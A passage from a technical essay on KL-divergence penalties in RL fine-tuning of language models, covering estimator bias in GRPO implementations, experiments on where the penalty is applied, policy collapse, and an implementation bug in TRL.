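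Dymetman also removed the memory limit, so that the network could represent the target exactly. The policy still collapsed when trained with a small β, because the strong early push towards correct outputs made it nearly deterministic before it could get close to the target. Starting from a model trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Both the limits of the network and the path of training can therefore cause collapse, and in a large model it would be hard to tell which was responsible.

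Both GX-Chen and colleagues and Dymetman describe reinforcement learning as distribution matching and use the same formula, but they disagree about whether the resulting target is desirable. For a problem with two valid methods that the reference model uses 95% and 5% of the time, both derive a target that keeps those proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this target collapsed because they want every good answer to have a high probability. Dymetman considers it ideal because it preserves as much of the reference model as perfect correctness allows. Neither better training nor more mathematics could settle this disagreement, because it is about what proportions a developer wants.

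### The penalty in the code

All these arguments assume that the training code minimises the divergence in the formula. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that common code does not. They found the problem in two open-source training projects, TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

The reverse KL is an average over the model's own outputs. Changing the model changes both the quantity being averaged and the probability of drawing each output. Software that differentiates an estimate made from samples already drawn accounts only for the first change. The simplest estimate is log(π/π₀), and its derivative is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so a penalty in this form adds noise to the gradient without changing its average.

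Many programs use a less noisy estimate:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

The added terms average to zero, so this is still a correct estimate of the reverse KL. But its derivative is not a correct estimate of the gradient:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=-\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

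This is the gradient of the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call "reverse". All of the penalty's effect comes from a term that programmers added to reduce noise.

The difference can be large. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and the trained model now gives A more often. The table shows the average pull back towards an even split, measured as the derivative with respect to the number that controls A.

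| Share of A | Intended reverse KL | Less noisy estimate | Simplest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0 |

Once B has nearly disappeared, the intended penalty does almost nothing to raise its probability, while the accidental one raises it strongly. But nearly all of that effect comes from the one sample in a thousand that is B. Most batches would contain no B, and the few that did would produce a very large update.

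Programs usually compute the penalty one token at a time on texts the trained model has written. Tang and Munos show that the less noisy estimate, computed this way, doesn't give the gradient of any standard divergence between whole texts.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how this affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using both estimates and putting the penalty either in the loss, where the software differentiates it, or in the reward, where it doesn't.

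| Estimate | Where the penalty goes | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Simplest | Loss | No | Unstable |
| Less noisy | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| Less noisy | Loss | No | Stable |

The one correct combination also gave better results in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. According to Shah and colleagues, training from human feedback with PPO used to put the penalty in the reward, and GRPO popularised putting it in the loss. The formula for the ideal policy may therefore describe the programs people ran in 2022 better than it describes many of those they ran in 2025.

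This makes some of the earlier evidence harder to interpret. Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty in their main comparison of algorithms. When they added a weak one to GRPO, single-try accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 fell considerably. A reader who accepted the penalty's usual label would count this as evidence against reverse KL. But if Yue and colleagues followed the published GRPO recipe, their penalty was closer to a forward KL, which should have preserved coverage.

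Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, correct a further error in the usual penalty. An unusual early token can lead to many unusual later tokens, but the usual penalty is computed separately for each token, so the penalty on the early token ignores this effect. Their version also counts the departures that follow. In their main experiment with a large model, this raised pass@16 on mathematics and kept the model's entropy higher than the usual penalties did. So a correctly computed reverse KL can help to preserve coverage, which is difficult to explain if reverse KL is the main cause of the loss. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because the new penalty also takes later tokens into account.

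They also show that GRPO doesn't maximise expected reward. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient for a problem with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so for large groups the algorithm in effect maximises

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead of p. A problem that the model solves on 1% of tries gets about five times as much weight as one that it solves half the time. On paper this should help to protect rare solutions, but with small groups most updates contain no rare solution to protect.

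Ordinary bugs can have similar effects. Bajaj describes one in TRL's version of GRPO, where a single line replaced the separate ratio for each token with an average over the whole text. The training loss went down as usual and the model seemed to improve. No one noticed the error until a contributor compared the code with the specification for the DeepSeek-V3 model.
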